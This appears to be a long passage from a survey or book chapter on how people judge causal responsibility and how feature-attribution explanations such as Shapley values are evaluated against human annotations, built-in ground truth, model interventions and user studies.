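Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, when a candidate wins a committee vote by 6 to 5, each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1, because changing any one of their votes would change the result. When the candidate wins by 11 to 0, each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6, because five other votes would have to change before theirs became pivotal. Shapley values also fall as the majority grows, from 1/6 to 1/11 if the supporters are the players, but they always add up to 1, while the responsibilities in the 6 to 5 vote add up to 6.

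*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) tested this rule on teams of four. The team wins if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does. In one experiment, 61 psychology students rated from 0 to 10 how much each player was to blame for a loss. For comparison, we can calculate A's Shapley value by starting with four successful players and letting those who failed fail one at a time. The player whose failure turns the win into a loss gets the blame for that order.

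| Players who failed | A's Shapley value | A's responsibility, $1/(N+1)$ | Average blame for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.08 | 0.33 | 5.75 |
| A, C and D | 0 | 0.25 | 3.69 |
| A, B and D | 0.17 | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| A and B | 0.50 | 1 | 6.95 |

Both rules put the four cases in the same order as participants did, though the difference between 5.75 and 6.00 was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment with 83 students in Jerusalem gave similar results for the first three cases. Simply dividing the blame among the players who failed can't explain these results, because three players failed in both the second and third cases.

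When all four players failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B. Shapley values reproduce this ordering, giving C and D 0.42 each and A and B 0.08 each, whereas the rule $1/(N+1)$ gives all four the same responsibility. The sizes of the Shapley values match participants' judgements less well. In the second case, A's failure was irrelevant because B succeeded, yet participants still gave A 3.69 points of blame. This resembles the reluctance to leave a useless player without gold, although here people were assigning blame instead of rewards.

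Lagnado and colleagues add a second quantity, criticality, which is how important a player seems before anyone has acted. They asked 40 people to rate it and found that the predictions of a simple heuristic had a correlation of 0.97 with their ratings. The heuristic gives full criticality to a player whose success the team needs, and divides it equally among players who can replace one another.

Criticality explains some judgements that pivotality can't. Suppose all four members of a team fail. None was pivotal if the team needed all four to succeed, whereas each was pivotal if one success would have been enough. Participants nevertheless held a player more responsible in the first case, where the player had been indispensable beforehand. Shapley values give each player 1/4 in both cases, because all four are interchangeable. When criticality stayed the same, though, participants held a pivotal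 player more responsible than one who was not pivotal.

The ratings in these experiments do not have to add up to a fixed total. Lagnado and colleagues conclude that people can hold several agents highly responsible for the same outcome without reducing each one's share to make room for the others. Shapley's efficiency axiom requires this reduction. Researchers who make participants divide a fixed number of points therefore impose the axiom, which some participants might not have followed otherwise.

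### Breaking a rule

In the experiments by Icard and colleagues, breaking a rule had the same kind of effect on causal judgements as being improbable. In an often-used example, a department's administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk and its professors may not, but both groups usually do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem, though both did what was usual.

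Reuter and colleagues found that a rule could affect causal judgements even when it had nothing to do with the outcome. In some versions of their story, company policy allowed only Alice to log in during the morning, so that someone would always be free to answer the phone. When both logged in at 9:00 and the computer sent its pointless email, 74 of 92 participants named Zoe alone. When Zoe broke the rule by logging in first and Alice followed later, 62.7% still named Zoe alone and only 14.7% named Alice, so the rule largely cancelled the preference for naming whoever logged in later.

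On one view, these judgements are mistakes. According to Mark Alicke's culpable control model, as Reuter and colleagues describe it, people first want to blame someone and then exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. A researcher who accepts this model would want to remove such effects from human judgements before using them as a standard.

Icard and colleagues argue instead that norms affect which alternatives people consider, and that this is how causal thinking ordinarily works. Their best evidence comes from cases where either person's action was enough to set off the detector. Participants saw someone who broke a rule as less of a cause than someone who kept it. A rule-breaker is no less blameworthy because someone else would have set off the detector anyway, so a desire to blame should have raised the ratings. Icard and colleagues allow that blame may have its own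 influence in some cases.

*Learning from explanations* gives a reason why such judgements could be useful. In its experiments, people who knew how the causes combined could infer from an explanation of the form "E because C" whether C was normal, and people who knew whether C was normal could infer how the causes combined. If listeners expect speakers to choose causes in this way, they learn more from hearing the professor named than the assistant. But a cause can be worth mentioning even if it contributed no more to the outcome than the other causes.

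How people use the word "cause" also doesn't settle what causation is. McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, accepts that norms influence people's judgements but argues that the evidence better supports an account of causation without norms.

Neither psychological theory explains all the data. When Reuter and colleagues changed the outcome to a bad one, in which the computer deleted important emails, the share of people who answered that neither woman caused it rose from 11.1% to 43.2%. Neither a broken norm nor a wish to blame explains the change, because no one had broken a rule and a separate group attributed almost no blame to either woman. People may have been reluctant to accuse someone who couldn't have known.

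The case for calling the effect of statistical rarity an error is weak, and supporters of Shapley values would have particular trouble making it, because Shapley values also depend on how likely each cause was. That is why the rare cause above gets 0.855 and the common one 0.055. Supporters would be inconsistent if they counted people's preference for the rare cause as support when both causes are necessary, but dismissed people's preference for the common cause as a bias when either is enough.

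### From agents and events to features

These experiments are easy to connect formally to feature attribution. If a model outputs 1 or 0, its average prediction when some features are known is the probability of a 1, so the known features correspond to events that have occurred. It is less clear whether people would treat a feature as they treat an event or a person.

Results that depend on what the people involved knew, intended or were allowed to do are poor guides to how people would judge features such as temperature, which have no knowledge or intentions. The chain studies show that these factors affect judgements. People stopped discounting late athletes' contributions when the athletes didn't know their teammates' scores, and they judged chains of physical events differently from chains of human actions. So the preference for the later of two log-ins gives little reason to expect that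 people would credit temperature over season.

The effects of rarity are more likely to carry over, since feature values can be unusual too. In the earlier example, a moving company hires only men who lift well, from a pool where 90% are men and half lift well. People would probably give more credit to lifting well, as marginal Shapley values do. If the company instead hires anyone who is male or lifts well, and half of the men and half of the women in the pool lift well, the average score is 0.95. Marginal and conditional Shapley values then both give each feature 0.025 for a man who lifts well, but people will give more credit to being male if they judge features as they judged the events in these experiments.

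Even this inference is limited, because the experiments by Icard and colleagues used causes that either happened or didn't, and neither cause affected the other. Temperature has many possible values, and the season affects it. Icard and colleagues list other causal structures and variables with more than two values as topics for further research.

People's ratings may also depend on whether they are asked about responsibility or causation. Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, describe a doctor choosing between two drugs for a patient who has one of two equally likely conditions. One drug works 60% of the time in either condition. The other always works in the first condition but only 20% of the time in the second. Both drugs have an overall success rate of 60%, but the first is more robust, meaning that its success depends less on circumstances.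 In an experiment that separated robustness from overall probability in this way, greater robustness raised people's ratings of how responsible an agent was for an outcome, but not their ratings of how strongly the action caused it. A study that asks which feature is "responsible" for a prediction may therefore get different ratings from one that asks how much each feature "caused" it.

Norms could affect judgements about features in another way. A feature can't break a rule, but people may think that a model should not use it. Someone who objects to using sex to predict income might call sex the cause of a prediction for the same reason that people blamed the professor for the missing pens. People would then give the feature more credit than any calculation based on the model and the data would justify.

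## Human annotations and ratings as a test of explanations of trained models

In many of the experiments described so far, participants knew the rule that produced the outcome. Nobody can write down such a rule for a neural network with millions of parameters, so researchers who want a human standard for its explanations ask people about the input instead. People mark the words in a text or the regions of a picture that they think matter, and an attribution scores highly if it highlights the same ones. Some researchers instead ask people to rate the explanation itself.

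Human annotations and ratings both measure plausibility, or how right an explanation seems to people, and both are common. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new methods of explainable AI (XAI) between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that evaluated their method quantitatively, 68 used plausibility, more than used any of the review's other 11 criteria.

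### From ten people's marks to a score

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, built a benchmark from 1,100 photographs and 400 texts. Ten Mechanical Turk workers annotated each item. They circled the areas of each photograph that explained the object in it, and in film reviews they selected the words and phrases that explained the positive or negative sentiment.

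The researchers then combined the ten sets of marks, giving each pixel or word a value between 0 and 1 that reflects how many workers chose it. For photographs, they traced the object's exact outline and deleted all marks outside it to correct for unsteady hands.

To score an attribution, they scale its values to the same range and compare the two maps pixel by pixel. If $a_p$ is the attribution's value for pixel $p$, $h_p$ is the value from the human marks, and there are $n$ pixels, then

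$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p} |a_p - h_p|$$

In an invented example, a photograph of a bee on a flower is divided into five regions of equal size. All ten workers mark the bee's body, six mark its wings, two mark its head, and none mark the flower or the leaves, so the human values are 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0. Suppose an attribution gives the regions, in the same order, 1, 0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0. The differences are 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, which average 0.16, so the score is 0.84.

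Many other benchmarks use intersection over union, which divides the area that both maps highlight by the area that at least one of them highlights. This requires a cut-off for what counts as highlighted. If we compare the same attribution with the outline of the whole bee, the result is 1/3 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 1/2 with a cut-off of 0.3. Mohseni and colleagues chose their measure partly to avoid setting a cut-off, but it depends on how much of the picture is empty. If the photograph had five more regions of sky that neither the workers nor the attribution highlighted, the score would rise from 0.84 to 0.92.

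### A classifier that looks at the flower

Jin and colleagues use the task of telling bees from flies to discuss explanations that highlight the flower instead of the insect. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell them apart from the flower alone, because the bees in its training photographs were usually on flowers and the flies were not. The table lists scores for four possible explanations of its classification of the photograph above.

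| Explanation | Body | Wings | Head | Flower | Leaves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Whole bee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Mostly the bee, partly the flower | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Exact copy of the human marks | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The only faithful explanation has the lowest score. A program that coloured in any insect it found, without using the classifier, would score 0.76. If a worker had marked the flower, suspecting that the classifier relied on it, the scores would not have changed, because the researchers would have deleted the mark for falling outside the bee.

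The example also matters for the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values. Marginal values would give all the credit to the flower, while conditional values would give some to the bee's body, because seeing a bee makes a flower more likely in photographs like these. Conditional values would therefore tend to match the human marks better, even though the workers only indicated what a bee looks like and never expressed a view about correlated features.

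### What the inference requires

To conclude that an attribution is faithful because it agrees with people's marks, one has to assume that

- the model uses the same evidence as people do,
- people can report that evidence accurately,
- people divide the credit among the pieces of evidence in the right way.

If all of this is true, the human marks correctly describe the model, and any attribution that matches them does too.

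The bee classifier violates the assumption of shared evidence, and high accuracy wouldn't have ruled this out. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images designed so that objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data without using the objects at the centre. Assuming shared evidence is also somewhat circular, since people often want an explanation in order to find out what evidence the model uses.

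It is harder to check whether people can report the evidence they used. Workers in the benchmark had to select what was most representative of the object, which is not quite the same as what they had used to recognise it. For living things, they tended to choose faces. People may rely on the face to recognise a dog, or the face may just be the part that best represents the whole animal.

People may also leave out evidence they would be embarrassed to mention. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film-review classifier that would change its verdict from negative to positive if the word "Iran" were replaced with "Hawaii". Human annotators would be reluctant to justify a verdict that way.

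The standard also depends on how people are asked. Mohseni and colleagues explained a classifier's decisions on 100 pictures of cats and dogs with Grad-CAM, which produces smooth heat maps from a network's internal activity. They then asked 200 other Mechanical Turk workers to rate from 1 to 10 how good the explanations were. The ratings correlated at only 0.43 with the scores based on the earlier workers' marks, and at 0.27 with scores based on the animals' outlines.

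Some of the difference came from the raters' habits. They penalized a heat map less for including background than for missing part of the animal. No one rated any heat map below 3, although several had benchmark scores below 0.3. The raters also gave LIME's blocky heat maps lower ratings than the smooth ones, a difference that the benchmark scores didn't explain.

The marks give almost no information about how people divide credit. The value of 0.6 for the bee's wings means that six out of ten workers marked them, not that the wings provide 60% as much evidence as the body. If all ten workers thought the wings mattered a little, the value would be 1. Marks also can't show that a region counts against the verdict, as a negative Shapley value can, and they don't have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, as Shapley values do. An annotation benchmark might show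 that people think temperature and season both matter to bike rentals, but not whether they would give the season −40 or −80.

### Ratings of faithfulness and actual faithfulness

Instead of inferring faithfulness from plausibility, a researcher could ask people to judge faithfulness directly. Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, did this for the automatic detection of hate speech. Eight participants judged 100 texts, each in four versions:

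- the verdict of BERT, a language model used here as the classifier,
- an explanation written by a GPT model on its own,
- an explanation by the GPT model after it had received BERT's verdict,
- an explanation by the GPT model that also drew on SHAP values for the words.

Participants gave 9,600 ratings in total, scoring every version for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness on five-point scales. All three kinds of GPT explanation scored about half to two-thirds of a standard deviation higher than the verdict alone. But the faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to the thesis's own measure of faithfulness, with every correlation below 0.03. Adding SHAP values raised the average faithfulness rating by about 0.17 points but did not make participants better at recognising which explanations were faithful by that measure.

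Aziz defined faithfulness using the words that annotators had marked in a dataset called HateXplain, so an explanation that relied on those words counted as faithful whether or not BERT had used them. The near-zero correlation is therefore between one group's ratings and another group's marks, and it isn't strong evidence that people can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. It supports the finding from the cat and dog pictures that human standards can conflict, but doesn't show how either standard relates to the model.

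The thesis also found, without relying on this measure, that participants' trust was 96–98% as high when the classification was wrong as when it was correct. The explanations evidently did little to help them notice errors, although eight people are too few to say how widely this holds.

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, separated faithfulness from plausibility more cleanly by making up the explanations. Their participants, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, imagined advising an organisation on whether to adopt various image classifiers, all 97% accurate. For each classifier they saw a heat map and an "F-score", the share of slightly altered inputs for which the explanation gives the same or nearly the same output as the model. A high score therefore means a faithful explanation.

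The researchers drew the heat maps in Adobe Illustrator. Each map highlighted either an irrelevant part of the picture or the part that was medically or biologically relevant. They set every F-score either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). This produced all four combinations of faithful or unfaithful with aligned or unaligned, where "aligned" means consistent with expert knowledge. Participants' recommendations ranged from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it).

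In one task, the classifier had to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which doctors know how to do but students don't. The table shows how much each change in the explanation raised the average recommendation.

| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| From unaligned to aligned, F-score high | 1.81 | 0.23 |
| From unaligned to aligned, F-score low | 1.11 | 0 |
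| From low to high F-score, heat map aligned | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| From low to high F-score, heat map unaligned | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Only the two effects of alignment on doctors were statistically significant. The same thing happened in two tasks with butterflies, where the researchers created experts by teaching participants how to tell the butterflies apart. Across all the expert groups, alignment raised recommendations significantly in each of eight comparisons, by 0.95 to 1.81 points, and faithfulness did so in none. (The paper prints its threshold for significance as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by its 36 tests is about 0.0014, and the results it marks as significant fit the larger figure.)

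Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on alignment and laypeople on faithfulness. The evidence about laypeople is weak, because faithfulness had a significant effect in only one of four comparisons, when doctors who had not learned to tell male from female butterflies judged unaligned heat maps.

The evidence about experts is much stronger, but not all of it shows a mistake. A doctor has good reason to reject a model if an accurate heat map shows that the model relies on the wrong part of the lung. Doctors did make a mistake with heat maps that had low F-scores. They had learned that such a map reveals little about the model, so its alignment should hardly have affected their recommendations, but it raised them by 1.11 points. One doctor wrote that the heat map was "more important than any F value stats".

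This is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve annotation benchmarks by recruiting experts. Experts know better than crowd workers which evidence is correct, but in this study that knowledge led them to overlook whether the explanation described the model. The study used invented explanations and only 44 people, so the size of the effect could differ with real explanations.

### Whether plausibility should count at all

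Jin and colleagues advise against using plausibility to choose or train explanation methods, mainly because prediction and explanation have different targets. Human labels are a sensible target for a classifier meant to label pictures as people do. But an explanation method, they argue, is more like a microscope and should reveal whatever the model does, even if no person would do it.

Jin and colleagues argue against choosing an explanation method for its plausibility, even when all the candidates are reasonably faithful, which is the most favourable case for plausibility. Their objection is that some predictions are wrong. If the classifier mistakes a fly for a bee, a heat map on the insect's body makes the error more convincing than a heat map on the flower would. They call plausible explanations of wrong predictions misleading, and point out that a method chosen for plausibility will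 produce more of them. In an earlier study of two medical imaging tasks, they found that explanations were no more plausible for correct predictions than for incorrect ones.

They also prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, a person who uses plausibility to decide when to accept the AI's answer cannot be more accurate than the better of the two alone. For example, if the AI is right 90% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and the person accepts the AI's answer in a random half of cases, together they are right 85% of the time. To beat both, the person must accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones, so explanations have to be more plausible when the AI is right.

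Another of their arguments is less convincing. In a causal diagram, they treat the human marks and the model as unconnected, and conclude that once the explanation is fixed, its plausibility gives no information about its faithfulness. But users of a benchmark compare different explanations, and across those the two qualities may well be correlated. The diagram also leaves out the possibility that a model resembles people because it learned from labels that people supplied. When a model does resemble people, plausibility is a useful clue to faithfulness, but the plausibility score can't show whether the model resembles them.

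One argument for annotations is that disagreement with them can be informative. The score of 0.44 for the flower explanation is a good reason to investigate the classifier. Jin and colleagues accept this use, and suggest measuring how well plausibility tracks a known bias or error. But here the annotations test the model, which only works if the attribution is known to be faithful. An attribution method chosen for its overlap with human marks may highlight the bee and hide the classifier's fault.

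Existing methods are not reliable enough for us to assume that their explanations are faithful. Jin and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others in which explanations were only sometimes reliable at exposing misleading cues in five image tasks. They also cite a study on detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, in which only two of six methods were highly sensitive to such a cue.

A different reply is that an explanation fails its purpose if nobody can follow it, however faithful it is. Jacovi and Goldberg show how this can happen in text classifiers with two parts, a selector that selects some of the words and a predictor that classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually accept the selected words as a faithful explanation, since the predictor had no other input. But the selector could classify the text itself and encode the result in its selection, for example by choosing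 words near the start of a positive review and near the end of a negative one. A reader who studied what the selected words mean would then learn nothing about the decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this worry was realistic by trying to guess the verdicts of such classifiers from only the positions of the selected words. For one method, their guesses about film reviews were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They note that this doesn't prove the predictor used the positions, only that it could have.

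This reply is sound, but it supports comprehensibility rather than plausibility. Jin and colleagues describe a heat map of the flower with a caption naming what it highlights. People don't think that a flower makes an insect a bee, but they can see from this explanation what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject plausibility as a goal, because users want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded of it. They ask that an explanation work the way its readers assume it does. In their design, the model first classifies the whole text, then selects words that should produce the same classification on their own, and checks that they do. A reader who takes the highlighted words as evidence for the classification is then correct.

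### Networks with known answers

If human marks can't serve as the correct answer, one alternative is to build a model whose correct answer is known. Zhang and colleagues did this after finding that a trained network might ignore the features they had designed for it. They set a network's weights by hand, giving it 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters so that it would resemble an ordinary image classifier.

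In the main task, each image contains patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network has to name the patch colour that covers the most pixels. It recognises each colour, counts the pixels and compares the counts. The researchers therefore know that each patch pixel raises the score for its own colour and lowers the scores for the others, and that background pixels have no effect.

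They measured how well an attribution picked out the relevant pixels with the $F_1$ score, which combines precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (the share of the relevant pixels that the attribution covers). A method passed if its $F_1$ score was at least 0.5. Failing on a network this simple is a bad sign, but passing shows little because the method might still fail on another network.

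DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks, passed when the researchers ignored the signs of its values. It failed when they took the signs into account, because it gave opposite signs to some pixels that were close together and had similar colours. Exact Shapley values for whole pixels, measured against the background colour, couldn't have opposite signs in this way, because adding a pixel of the winning colour always raises that colour's score, whatever order the pixels are added in. The failure therefore comes from the approximation and isn't evidence against Shapley values themselves.

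Other results depended on the reference image used for comparison. Integrated gradients, which adds up the effects of gradually changing the reference image into the actual one, passed when the reference had the true background colour but failed when the reference was black, even though the true background was nearly black. A person looking at the heat maps would have had no obvious way to tell which reference was right.

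Zhang and colleagues also used their network to examine a popular test of faithfulness that requires no human judges. The test inserts or deletes pixels in order of their attributed importance and records how the output changes. The edited images can be unlike any in the training data, and a trained network may respond to them unpredictably. When the researchers built this unpredictability into their network, the insertion test's ranking of attribution methods had a correlation of 0.02 with the true ranking, compared with 0.42 without it. Marginal Shapley values have a similar weakness because they also rely on unrealistic inputs.

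### Changing features inside a language model

Another option is to change something inside a trained model and measure the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP this way on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which represents the activity in one layer of a model as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise.

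They had 32,768 of these features, computed from sentences in film reviews. They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the features whether a sentence was positive or negative, and used SHAP to measure each feature's contribution to a probe's prediction. They then increased each of 116 features in turn and measured how far the language model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

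SHAP values were moderately good at identifying which features had large effects, with correlations of 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant. Different attribution methods agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than they agreed with the measured effects. So agreement between methods does not prove that an explanation is faithful, and neither does agreement with people.

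The SHAP values were exact for the linear probe they explained. The researchers, however, measured effects on GPT-2, because they wanted to know which features matter to the language model. A probe can use information about sentiment that GPT-2 represents but does not use when it chooses between those two words.

The poor result for direction is also partly due to how the researchers averaged. They took each feature's mean SHAP value over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, this is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its average in those sentences and its average in a set of reference sentences. Both sets came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference, and therefore the sign of the mean SHAP value, is largely due to chance. The probe's raw weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. When the researchers used SHAP values from individual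 sentences, for active features only, the correlations with direction were positive but small, at 0.14 and 0.09 for the two probes.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of the change. They either deleted the only emotional word or added a short clause containing one, and checked whether features whose activity had changed received higher SHAP values than randomly chosen ones. For added words, a feature that had changed ranked above one that hadn't about 79% of the time. For deleted words, this fell to 52%, hardly better than guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

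These results come from one layer of one small model, but they are based on measured effects, which human ratings of heat maps cannot provide.

### What remains to be divided

Tests like these can show that a feature matters, and often in which direction, but they don't show how to divide credit among features. AttributionLab makes every relevant pixel equally important by design. If there are two relevant pixels and an attribution gives them 1 and 0.2, its precision is perfect but its recall is 0.6, so its $F_1$ score is 0.75 instead of 1. The benchmark therefore penalises unequal shares, which is reasonable for interchangeable pixels but doesn't help when features play different roles.

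Changing one feature at a time can also miss part of the features' combined effect. In the story of the three men who scored 5, 4 and 0 and earned $5 for the best score, removing the first man would cost the group $1, and removing either of the others would cost nothing. These effects are real, but they add up to only $1 of the $5. Removing one man at a time doesn't reveal the remaining $4, because either of the first two men would earn it without the other. Xie and Al-Moubayed also changed groups of features together, which measures a group's total effect but not how much of it is due to each member.

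Their test also did not include the kind of chain that distinguishes causal from marginal Shapley values. All of its features are in the same layer, where one feature does not act through another. Testing a chain would require features in successive layers, so that changing an earlier feature could change a later one.

Even after trying every possible intervention, we would still have to choose a rule for dividing credit. Someone who tried every combination of the three men would know exactly what each group could earn. Those earnings would be consistent with both paying the men $3, $2 and $0, as the Shapley value does, and giving all $5 to the man with the best score.

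## Shapley explanations in the hands of analysts and lay users

Most people who use feature attributions at work never have to divide credit among features themselves. A fraud analyst, for example, gets a risk score for a card payment, with a chart of the features that contributed to it, and must decide whether the payment is fraudulent. One could therefore choose among the Shapley variants by testing which one helps such users most.

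Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight variants in this way. Five of the seven researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, using five datasets on pregnancy risks, personal loans, home-equity credit, income and card fraud.

### One estimator for eight variants

All eight variants use Shapley's formula and differ only in how they fill in the unknown features. They are hard to compare because an exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every set of features, and the 54 features in the fraud data form about 18 quadrillion sets. Software therefore takes shortcuts that differ between variants, so two explanations may disagree because of the shortcuts rather than how the variants fill in the unknown features.

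To avoid this, the researchers used the same estimator throughout. It relies on a result that Lundberg and Lee used for SHAP, that Shapley values are the solution to a weighted regression. One looks for credits $\phi_i$ that add up to the whole difference between the prediction and $v(\emptyset)$, and that also come as close as possible to $v(S)$ for the sets in between:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

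Here $d$ is the number of features, and the weights $\pi(S)$ are largest for very small and very large sets.

In the first hiring example, under the marginal rule, fixing "male" alone changes the average score by 0 and fixing "good lifter" alone raises it by 0.4. The two credits must add up to 0.5. The regression minimises $\phi_{\text{male}}^2 + (0.4 - \phi_{\text{lifter}})^2$, which gives 0.05 for "male" and 0.45 for "good lifter", the Shapley values found earlier. Under the conditional rule, the two changes are 0.056 and 0.5, and the same regression gives 0.028 and 0.472.

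For each variant, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a neural network to produce the credits for any case, rather than solving the regression separately for each case. They trained it by minimising the same sum, averaged over many cases. Because the procedure is the same for every variant, differences between the explanations should come from $v(S)$.

They checked the networks against a slower calculation that solves the regression case by case. For six variants, the two methods identified the same feature as most important 80% to 90% of the time. Agreement was only 63% for conditional values and 53% for a counterfactual variant, so the comparison is less reliable for these two.

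### What the reviewers saw and decided

For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the most credit, and short automatic sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look through the case's data. They then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. The explanation variant changed at random from case to case, and participants did not know which one they saw. Some cases had no explanation.

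Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, but 25 already knew about Shapley explanations, so most of the others were not ordinary members of the public. On four of the five datasets, however, fewer than one in seven participants claimed any knowledge of the data's subject matter.

The table shows the estimated effects after adjustment for differences between participants, datasets, models and cases. The first three columns of numbers are odds ratios, where the odds are the probability of an answer divided by the probability of its opposite. For confidence, which had three levels, the odds are those of a higher rating. Effects on confidence, accuracy and time are relative to cases with no explanation. Effects on clarity are relative to the average explanation, because clarity can't be rated without an explanation.

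| Variant | Source of the unknown values | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-marginal | Each feature's own distribution, separately | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| Counterfactual | An altered case with a different prediction | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Conditional | Cases similar in the known features | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Marginal | The overall joint distribution | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
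| Mean baseline | The feature's average | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Uniform | Any value in a range, equally likely | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 1.11 |
| Filtered conditional | Cases with model scores in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| Zero baseline | Zero | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.16 |

Participants rated joint-marginal explanations the clearest, with an odds ratio of 1.52, compared with 0.57 for the zero baseline. If they called the average explanation clear half of the time, these ratios would mean they called joint-marginal explanations clear 60% of the time and zero-baseline explanations clear 36% of the time. Joint-marginal was the only variant significantly clearer than average, while the bottom three were significantly less clear. Joint-marginal's lead of 0.27 to 0.35 over the next four variants could still be due to chance, because both estimates in each comparison have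 standard errors of 0.14 to 0.19.

The results of Oliveira e Silva and colleagues give little support to their suggestion that people may find explanations that are "true to the model" easier to follow. Marginal values are true to the model in the same sense, but they scored slightly below conditional ones. The uniform and zero-baseline variants also ignore correlations between known and unknown features, and participants found both confusing.

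No variant significantly changed how often participants made the right decision, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that explanations are useless. For joint-marginal values, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from 76% to 87% of the time with one.

According to the abstract, explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". All eight odds ratios are above 1, ranging from 1.02 to 1.58, but the increase is clear only for conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline values. Judging by the standard errors, it is just significant for filtered conditional values. It could be due to chance for the other four variants, which include joint-marginal and marginal.

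Explanations didn't save time. The median review took 16% longer with the zero baseline and 11% longer with the uniform variant than with no explanation, and no variant reliably shortened the slowest reviews.

### Confidence and automation bias

The researchers see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when it is wrong. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry, but it does not demonstrate this bias. A study would have to show that people agree with wrong predictions more often when those predictions are explained.

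Participants relied on the model to some extent. The further its score was from the truth, the less likely they were to decide correctly, with an odds ratio of 0.19. But this estimate pools all the cases and doesn't show whether explanations made people rely on the model more.

It is also unclear why conditional and counterfactual values raised confidence most. The networks estimated these two variants worst, so participants often saw a different top feature than the exact calculation would have given. Their confidence may have had little to do with the rules these variants are supposed to represent.

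### Automatic metrics and the missing causal values

Developers often use automatic metrics, which require no participants, to choose between attribution methods. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculated several, including how quickly the model becomes uncertain as the top-ranked features are removed, how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and how concentrated the credit is on a few features. None of the metrics was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Concentrated explanations were associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume that people prefer them.

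The zero baseline did best on the removal test and worst on clarity. Filtered conditional values had the most concentrated credit and did best on a test that adds features back in order of importance, but participants rated them the second most confusing. The mismatch may arise because the metrics use all the features, up to 54, while participants saw only four.

The mismatch doesn't count against the metrics as tests of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation can be confusing. The researchers recommend keeping the metrics for debugging, with separate tests of how people respond to explanations.

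The audit left out causal Shapley values on the grounds that they take too much computing and require strong causal assumptions, whereas a production system has to respond within milliseconds. The audit's own method weakens the point about speed, because it does the slow computation during training and then needs only a single pass through a network for each variant. The need for causal knowledge is a better reason, because someone would have to arrange the 54 fraud features into a causal order. This would be much less work for the pregnancy data, with six clinical measurements, or the income data, with ten features. The audit therefore doesn't show whether people find causal values clear or make better decisions with them.

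### A placebo for explanations

The audit's control was a case with no explanation, so some of the added confidence might come from seeing any chart. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) had earlier used a stricter control, a "placebo explanation" made of random numbers.

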